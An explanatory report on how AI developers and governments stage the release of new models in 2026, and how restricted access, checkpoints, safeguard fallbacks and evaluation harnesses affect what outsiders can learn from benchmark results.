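# Staged rollouts, waitlists and trusted-tester tiers: what outsiders can learn about a new AI model before everyone can use it

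## What is a staged release, and what does it let outsiders see?

In a staged rollout, or staged release, a developer opens an artificial intelligence model to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. The model starts in limited preview, when only invited or approved users have access. It may later reach general availability, when any customer in a served country can use it without individual approval. Most of the models involved are large language models, which produce text or computer code in reply to a written prompt. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually run these models on their own servers, so they can easily stage a release by deciding which accounts have access.

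Companies and governments restrict access in four main ways, and often combine them.

In an enterprise-first launch, selected businesses get the model before the public does, or instead of the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to partners in its Project Glasswing programme, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Simon Willison, a programmer who was not a partner, quoted the company's statement that it did not plan to make the model generally available (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

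A region limit restricts access to a model based on the user's country, nationality or ownership. Either the company or a government can set one. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for its model GPT-3 only for developers in "supported countries". In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this in effect forced the company to take them off the market, so Americans lost access too.

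Usage tiers are classes of account that get different models, settings and amounts of use depending on their price or spending history. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it planned a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, for that July. This version would produce up to 750 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) per second, and only select customers would have it at first.

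The last kind is the private beta, a limited preview for people admitted from a waitlist or for trusted testers, who are people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved. GPT-3 began with a waitlist. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to use the company's upcoming models as trusted testers. In 2026, according to Neowin, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, first to people who defend critical infrastructure.

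### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The practice took its present shape in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training, and models with more of them generally wrote better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI planned to learn from each size before deciding about the next.

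Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of writing). A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models used the vocabulary of their sources, and Grover, an existing detector of machine-written text, detected far fewer of their outputs than of ordinary GPT-2's.

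The Cornell study was the most relevant to the release decision. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had first tested a few hand-picked news stories from each model. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. Picking the best outputs hid differences among the ordinary ones, so in a second study they took 300 stories per model with only automatic cleaning. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated it for believability, accuracy and clarity. Mean credibility, rescaled to a range of 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant.

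Solaiman and colleagues took this as a sign of diminishing returns to size, and counted the partners' work among their reasons for publishing the full model. The evidence was rather thin for that purpose, because every story continued the same opening sentence, about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and samples of 200 can miss a modest difference. Still, outsiders measured the model before the decision to publish it, when the public could not yet run it.

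During those nine months, everyone else could learn less from the smaller models than they seemed to offer. OpenAI could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time with a simple detector, but the largest model's only 74% of the time. More elaborate detectors trained on the output of small models also did worse on the output of large ones. Anyone who tested defences on the public model alone would have been too optimistic about how well they worked on the largest. OpenAI partly fixed this in May by publishing samples from all four sizes, so people could read the largest model's text six months before they could prompt it.

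With GPT-3, OpenAI reversed the arrangement, giving a few people the powerful model and everyone else nothing. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model on the company's machines. OpenAI approved users and reviewed the software they built before it could go live. It could also cut users off, which it could not do to anyone who had downloaded GPT-2. The first public impressions came from the people it let in. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, a magazine article from that summer, opens with an enthusiastic tweet from a developer who had been playing with the model and treats it as typical of the reaction on social media. By September the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications, according to OpenAI (2020). The waitlist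 lasted seventeen months, until 18 November 2021.

### Released, and usable

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) goes beyond the terms "open" and "closed" and distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Users of a hosted model can do little more than type prompts into a website or app. An API allows more systematic research, and a downloadable model allows still more because users can alter it. At several of these levels, a developer can separately decide whether to admit everyone or only a chosen group.

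The staged level fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes movement between levels. Stability AI, for instance, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights (the trained parameters) later, but they leaked after twelve days.

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named the approach OpenAI had taken with GPT-3, in which a developer keeps the model and lets people interact with it at arm's length. The developer must limit what users can do with the system and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The second requirement rules out some of the most informative experiments an outside evaluator could run. The Middlebury group, for example, had GPT-2 itself and could fine-tune it on extremist texts, which a user who can only send prompts cannot do.

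Even a downloadable model may be out of reach in practice. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguished release, which makes a component of a system available, from access, which depends on whether people can actually use it. They grouped the obstacles to access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and software) and utility (qualities such as the languages a model handles). Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed form needed at least eight specialised processors, at a cost of about $200,000. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that an interface can hide content filters applied to a model, which skew people's impression of how well it performs.

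### Five filters between a model and the public record

Outsiders work under partial observability, which means they have to infer the state of something from incomplete or filtered observations. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one of its researchers mentioned a 27-year-old bug that the company had found in the operating system OpenBSD. Willison looked up the public fix and saw that the surrounding code was 27 years old, which gave him good reason to think the bug was real. But he could not know how many attempts the model had needed or how many false alarms it had raised.

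Five filters stand between what a model can do and what the public record contains.

1. *Who has access.* The preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 went to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose their names, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted, so outsiders did not know whom to ask.

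2. *Which version they get.* Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is the safeguarded version, and it passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described. This automatic substitution is a fallback. Somebody who tests Fable 5 on such questions is partly testing Opus 4.8.

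3. *How much they can run.* GPT-5.6 Sol came with a "max" setting that gives it the most time to reason and an "ultra" mode that divides work among several agents. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of output for Sol and $6 for Luna, the cheapest model of the family. Ten million tokens of test answers therefore cost $300 from one and $60 from the other, and a tester with a small budget will try fewer tasks, fewer times, on lower settings.

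4. *What they may publish.* OpenAI's standard agreement for GPT-2 required partners to submit a manuscript 30 days before sending it to any publisher, and to wait for written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Pressure can also work without a contract, since a tester may fear losing access after an unflattering report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed for this reason that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early testers.

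5. *When.* Serious research on a system's social effects takes several weeks at least, and sometimes years, by Solaiman's estimate of 2023. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted thirteen days. The product can also change in the meantime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had made "many changes" after talks with the government, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported on the day of the general release. If any of those changes touched the model or its safeguards, a finding from June need not hold for the product of July.

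A finding becomes public only if it gets through all five filters, so a lack of reports is hard to interpret. If nobody has reported a new model designing a working computer virus, the model may be unable to do it. It is also possible that no tester with the right skills had access, or that the testers had a version that refuses, could not afford enough attempts, signed a confidentiality agreement, or have not finished testing. The filters can also introduce selection bias, because the people a company selects and the results they feel free to share may differ systematically from the rest.

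### Why companies stage releases

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and that is still the reason companies cite most prominently, but there are others. OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the weights: the API would bring in revenue for its research, such large models take money and expertise to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. It also wanted outside developers to explore what the model could do, which is ordinary product testing. Limited computing capacity can also hold back a launch, as can legal restrictions such as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

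The newest motive for a staged release is a government request. Before GPT-5.6, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) observes that release gradients, structured access and staged release all describe choices a developer makes, and proposes that regulators administer access tiers. The GPT-5.6 preview fell somewhere between a developer's choice and a regulator's. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and that it did not want such a process to become the norm. A White House official told Axios that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both statements can be true, because a request is not an order, but they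 leave outsiders unsure how free OpenAI was to refuse.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also said it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools, and that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. It attributed the limit on the fast version to capacity. With so many reasons given, an outsider can rarely tell which was decisive, or whether the company would have launched the same way without one of them.

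A restricted release is evidence about a model, but what it suggests depends on the company's motive. A model withheld as too dangerous is probably capable, while one withheld because the servers are full may only be expensive to run or in great demand. Anthropic said it had limited Mythos purely for safety. A month after the launch, Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics suspected the company could not have handled the extra demand. Willison allowed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, though he thought the caution was justified in this case. Outsiders cannot infer the motive from a short list of partners, because a company would start with one whether it feared misuse or lacked hardware.

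## Who could use the leading models of 2026, and in what order?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the leading models of 2026, and each gave at least one of them first to organisations that defend computer systems. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owners repair them, but it can also help attackers break in. Early access gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Anthropic chose its defenders through Project Glasswing, OpenAI through Daybreak and Google through Fairwind. In June the US government also had a say in who got access first.

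### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Roughly 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview from early April, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They ran it on their own code and had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. That day Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before starting. The new group included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people in each case.

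Demand was much greater than this. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and the company was still working on a formal programme for deciding who would get its less restricted models.

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need very robust safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). A forecaster who read the 2 June statement could reasonably have expected a wait of months.

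The two announcements are consistent because Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model let Anthropic release the class while holding back the abilities it was worried about. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. The "public" meant paying customers. *Behold Mythos!*, a June article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists professional and enterprise subscriptions and the API as the ways to get Fable 5.

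Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. A US export order interrupted access to both models later that month, but their successors were divided in the same way. Amazon offered Fable 5.1 to its cloud customers from 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed in November, while Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 went only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways to apply, a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so outside testers should assume that the company can see their tests.

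### The executive order and the preview of GPT-5.6

On 2 June, the day Anthropic enlarged Glasswing, President Trump announced an executive order on early government access to AI models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary for its clients, describes a framework that would be voluntary.

1. National security agencies set up a classified testing process that determines which systems count as "covered frontier models".
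2. A developer can ask the government to assess whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the public release, with protections for trade secrets and confidentiality.
4. The developer's early access can also extend to "trusted partners" whom the government selects, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, have time to prepare.

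The order does not require licensing or testing and gives the government no veto, so developers decide when to release. Outsiders would learn little directly from the process because the tests are classified, but they might notice which organisations got a model early.

The first case arose before the framework existed. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 while the administration was still building its testing process, Axios reported. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to a source, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. That sounds much more like clearance than the order's terms suggest.

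It is not entirely clear who chose the roughly 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the US government approved each one individually. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report, also says the administration approved them. OpenAI described them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI probably drew up the list and officials agreed to it, but it is not known whether they removed any companies.

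These companies could use the models only through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models came to ChatGPT on 9 July, when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available. The flagship, Sol, was open in ChatGPT to subscribers on the Plus plan and above, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). The new models could take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). The preview lasted 13 days, very close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in a memo to employees.

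OpenAI argued that such previews should not become the norm, because government-approved access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted this one as a short-term step because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a quick release, but its point about defenders is fair, since about 20 companies is few compared with the roughly 200 organisations that Anthropic had by then admitted or invited. OpenAI did not object to staged releases in general, and it staged the release of its next flagship model too.

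The government's framework was due in August but was still not fully developed on 26 June, according to ABC News. When OpenAI announced its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September, it attributed the delay and the order of access to its own safety rules, and mentioned neither the framework nor a government request. The government may have reviewed Astra confidentially, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that the framework determined who got the model first.

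### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already vetting security specialists before the GPT-5.6 preview. In mid-April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, with $10 million in API grants for vetted security organisations. It planned to distribute the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more broadly than Anthropic had distributed Mythos, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026).

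OpenAI then sorted customers into three levels for Daybreak, a wider set of security products, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. General users had GPT-5.5. Customers OpenAI had verified could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for defensive work, and those with specialised, authorised work could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

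OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. It started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The next day, 4 September, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that the rollout had also reached Plus subscribers. They got Astra in Codex and in Work, an agent for longer jobs. Notebookcheck found that they needed the more expensive Pro plan to use it in the ordinary chat window.

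One day is too short to repair much, and the first organisations did not get the most useful version anyway. At launch, Astra would review code and write patches but not proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised Daybreak members looser safeguards "in the coming weeks". Until then, only a small group of alpha testers could use the model for advanced security work. A tier called Daybreak Blue was to come next. Access to Astra's hacking ability therefore depended far more on admission to one of these groups than on the date of general release.

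Unlike some OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Terra did not go to a selected group first. The model, which is fast and efficient, began rolling out to all the main paid plans and the API on 26 October, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

### Fairwind and Gemini 4

Google opened Fairwind on 2 September with more than 650 partners worldwide. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology platforms whose software millions of others rely on. Flynn writes that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers can exploit the new abilities. The first model offered was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which worked with CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws.

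Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that the company runs background checks on applicants and that partners may not share or resell access to the cyber models. Only a partner's internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) may use the models, and the partner must track which employees use them.

Google announced its new flagship on 30 September in a post that presented the model as built for coding, office work and cyber defence, and "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Cybersecurity defenders got it first (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they were a select group within Fairwind, so there were probably far fewer than 650 of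 them, and that they got the model without its guardrails. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, in a second post with the same title (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Google and OpenAI both gave defenders access first, but on different terms. Google gave its defenders exclusive access for 13 days to a less restricted model than the public later got. OpenAI gave most of its defenders the same cautious model as everyone else, about a day early.

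Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 29 October, again for cyber defenders only. It had already beaten Claude Opus 5.5 on a prominent index (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). The public therefore could not try the top-ranked model.

### The order of access, model by model

| Model | First outside users | Who chose them | Next groups | General availability | What stayed restricted |
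|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April: about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing | Anthropic | From 2 June: about 150 more organisations | Never | The whole model |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June: paying customers | No selection | None | 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview | Its own answers to some hacking and biology requests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June: organisations with Mythos Preview | Anthropic | After the June interruption: a set of US organisations | None | The whole model |
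| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: about 20 companies | OpenAI, with US government approval | None | 9 July, after 13 days | Sol in ChatGPT, for users without a paid plan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September: some Daybreak organisations, number undisclosed | OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT users, then wider Daybreak access to security work | From 4 September for Plus subscribers, after 1 day | Advanced security work |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September: selected Fairwind partners, number undisclosed | Google | None | 13 October, after 13 days | The form without guardrails |
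| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October: paying plans and the API | No selection | None | 26 October | Use in the ordinary chat window |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 October: cyber defenders | Google | None at launch | Not at launch | The whole model, at launch |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November: the public (Fable), vetted security teams and life scientists (Mythos) | Anthropic, for Mythos only | None | November, for Fable only | Mythos 5.2 |

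The intervals of 63 days, 13 days and 1 day are weak evidence of a trend towards faster release. The 63 days separate two different models, because the public never got Mythos Preview itself. The intervals are also not in chronological order, since Argon's 13 days came after Astra's single day. Each interval starts with a public announcement and leaves out anything earlier, such as the weeks of delay inside OpenAI before Astra was announced.

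The last column is more consistent. From June onwards, the companies usually released a flagship to the public fairly soon but reserved some of its abilities for people they had vetted. Even with Opus 5.5, which Amazon's cloud customers could use from 22 September, customers must apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use the advanced security abilities, so general availability alone does not let outsiders test them.

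### Who the first users were, and what they had reason to examine

Most of the known first users were security teams, and most of them worked for governments, large companies or the maintainers of widely used software. Anthropic chose partners by how many people an attack on their code could harm, and Google by how much society depends on them, so a small firm or a lone researcher would have had trouble meeting either standard, though Anthropic did name safety testers among the groups it wanted to add later. Even large organizations did not always have access. Semafor reported that the Pentagon had banned Mythos and affirmed the ban on the day Astra came out.

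A security team has good reason to find out whether a model can spot real flaws in its code, how many of the alarms are false, and whether the patches work. Outsiders badly want to know these things too, and the teams can check them against software they understand better than anyone else does. Security teams have much less reason to examine how well a model teaches algebra, whether it gives sound medical advice or how easily it changes people's political opinions. Fairwind's terms would rule such work out, because they limit partners to tasks such as authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research.

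OpenAI's testers before the launch of Astra covered a wider range of abilities than any of the security programmes did, although still mostly those used in well-paid professional work. The launch announcement quotes people at the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, and at four companies that had tried the model on their own work: Cognition (programming), Harvey (law), Jane Street (trading) and Higgsfield AI (creative production). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gave biologists their own route to access.

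The unnamed companies in the GPT-5.6 preview are harder to place. They had the model in a programming tool and an API, but not in ChatGPT. People outside OpenAI could not begin to observe how it dealt with a worried parent there, or a student trying to get out of an essay, until 9 July.

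## Is the model that outsiders test the one that matters?

Even people with early access may be testing something other than the model everyone else will use. The developer may still be training the model, safeguards may pass some questions to a different one, or the tester's own software may limit its performance. On public comparison sites, testers may not know which model they are judging. In 2026, such differences changed the scores of a single named model by anything from a fraction of a point to 80 points.

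### An earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during its development. Outsiders who test a model before launch often get a checkpoint that the developer later improves, and the model's name may stay the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Its hardest tests were "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks from a foothold inside them. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Neither range has active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so both are easier to attack than a well-protected network.

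AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first round, in which each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

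GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview and half the newer one's total. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the mixing of these versions as one reason some people thought the two models were equally capable. Those people may have been right about the older checkpoint, but Project Glasswing's partners never had it. They had the stronger one from the start, so the institute's first report understated the capabilities of the model they were already using.

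The choice of tests added to the confusion. On many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons, the best models already scored close to the maximum, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Epoch AI's combined cyber index, which included newer and harder tests, put the April version well ahead of GPT-5.5.

But with only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time, even if the two checkpoints were equally good. The better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger is that it also finished Cooling Tower, and that Epoch AI came to the same view from a wider set of tests.

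Developers' own safety tests can have this weakness too. Anthropic hired experts to try to get help with biological weapons from Mythos 5, and ran trials of how much the model helped teams of people. Most of this work used an earlier version of the model without the usual training against harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar. That may well be right, but the two rounds on Mythos Preview are a reason to check.

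### Fable 5 and the model behind it

Claude Fable 5 was difficult to test because flagged prompts could fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) decided which prompts to flag, and the result depended on where the user had entered the prompt. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered and the app notified the user. Through the API, the request failed unless the customer had turned fallback on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared only as a separate event in the logs, so testers had to search for it to find out which model had responded, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

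Testers therefore had to choose how to count the flagged tasks, and they chose differently.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, tested Fable 5 before its launch with fallback on, which meant that some tasks went to Opus 4.8 and its answers counted toward Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and most of these were science questions. The combined score was 64.9, nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model.

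Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, also used fallback for its main scores, but it published a second set that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures made almost no difference over the whole Vals Index, because few of the tasks touched on the flagged topics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

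The same problem affected Fable 5.1 in September, as Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows. The table gives Vals AI's results for both models.

| Test | Model | Score with fallback | Score with flagged tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a mix of professional tasks) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Legal Research Bench | Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% |
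| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench (working out how compiled software operates) | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 percentage points, or about 74 questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place. Opus 4.8 presumably got some other blocked questions wrong, so the safeguards must have blocked more than 74, perhaps two-fifths of the test. Fable 5 was probably right on more than nine in ten of the questions it did answer. Its score of 55.56% is low because of the blocked questions, so the 93 models that scored higher don't necessarily know more science.

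What the model can do may differ from what its users receive. Mythos 5, which runs on the same weights without the new safeguards, scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own tests, which is the best available measure of the model's ability. A user of Anthropic's apps could expect something like 93%, with some of the answers coming from Opus 4.8. A developer who used the API with fallback off would have received correct answers to about 56% of the questions and no answer to many of the rest. All three figures are sound as long as each is used only for the case it describes.

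The substitution seems to do little harm on GPQA Diamond, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at it. The effect is clearer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those. If the interruptions had been random, Fable 5 should have lost about a fifth of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 and scored nearly 87%. It lost more than two-thirds of that lead. Perhaps the flagged tasks were the ones where the stronger model helped most, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task itself lowers the score. With 445 trials, some of the extra loss may also be noise.

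*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks, developed with more than 250 industry experts. Its evaluators tried to separate the two models' results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. This is the most informative of the three approaches, but it doesn't estimate how Fable 5 would have done on the tasks it was not allowed to finish. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile, because the evaluators put the share of refused tasks at about 35%, while a simple average gives 22.0% only if that share was about 15%.

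The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score for Fable 5 at the time, because it would not submit its private questions under Anthropic's data-retention rule.

A careful test of a safeguarded version can go out of date even if the underlying model doesn't change. Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier when it brought Fable 5 back after the interruption in June. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, repeated its tests, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on software engineering, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on professional services tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

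### GPT-6 Astra's settings, and o3's

A language model needs software around it, called a harness, to do a long task. The harness determines which tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see and what happens when its memory fills up. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the harness accounted for much of the model's most quoted score.

That score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games and has to work out the rules for itself. The scoring also considers how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that figure and the 62.7% that Astra scored at its highest reasoning effort in the foundation's standard harness. Astra got the higher score with a "provider adapter", which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. The gap was wider at low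 reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

OpenAI had explained the difference in July, before anyone outside could use Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the games. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older parts of the record instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

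Both harnesses are reasonable choices. ARC Prize wants to compare companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks an artificial general intelligence should manage without special help. OpenAI wants conditions like those in its products, and any customer can switch on the features in question. The adapter is probably the better guide for somebody deciding whether to buy Astra for long jobs. The standard harness is probably better for judging how far Astra is ahead of its rivals, at least until every rival has had a run with its own best harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a hint of what such runs might show. It reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

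Scores from the two harnesses should not be compared with each other. Many reports, including The Next Web's launch story, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the standard harness. OpenAI had printed both numbers in one row of its results, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in about two months.

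Other outside results for Astra were less striking than the headline scores in OpenAI's launch announcement. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. The announcement included that result too, but much further down. A broad index can hide real gains. Astra made up far fewer answers on a test of knowledge, though it got worse at some kinds of economically valuable work.

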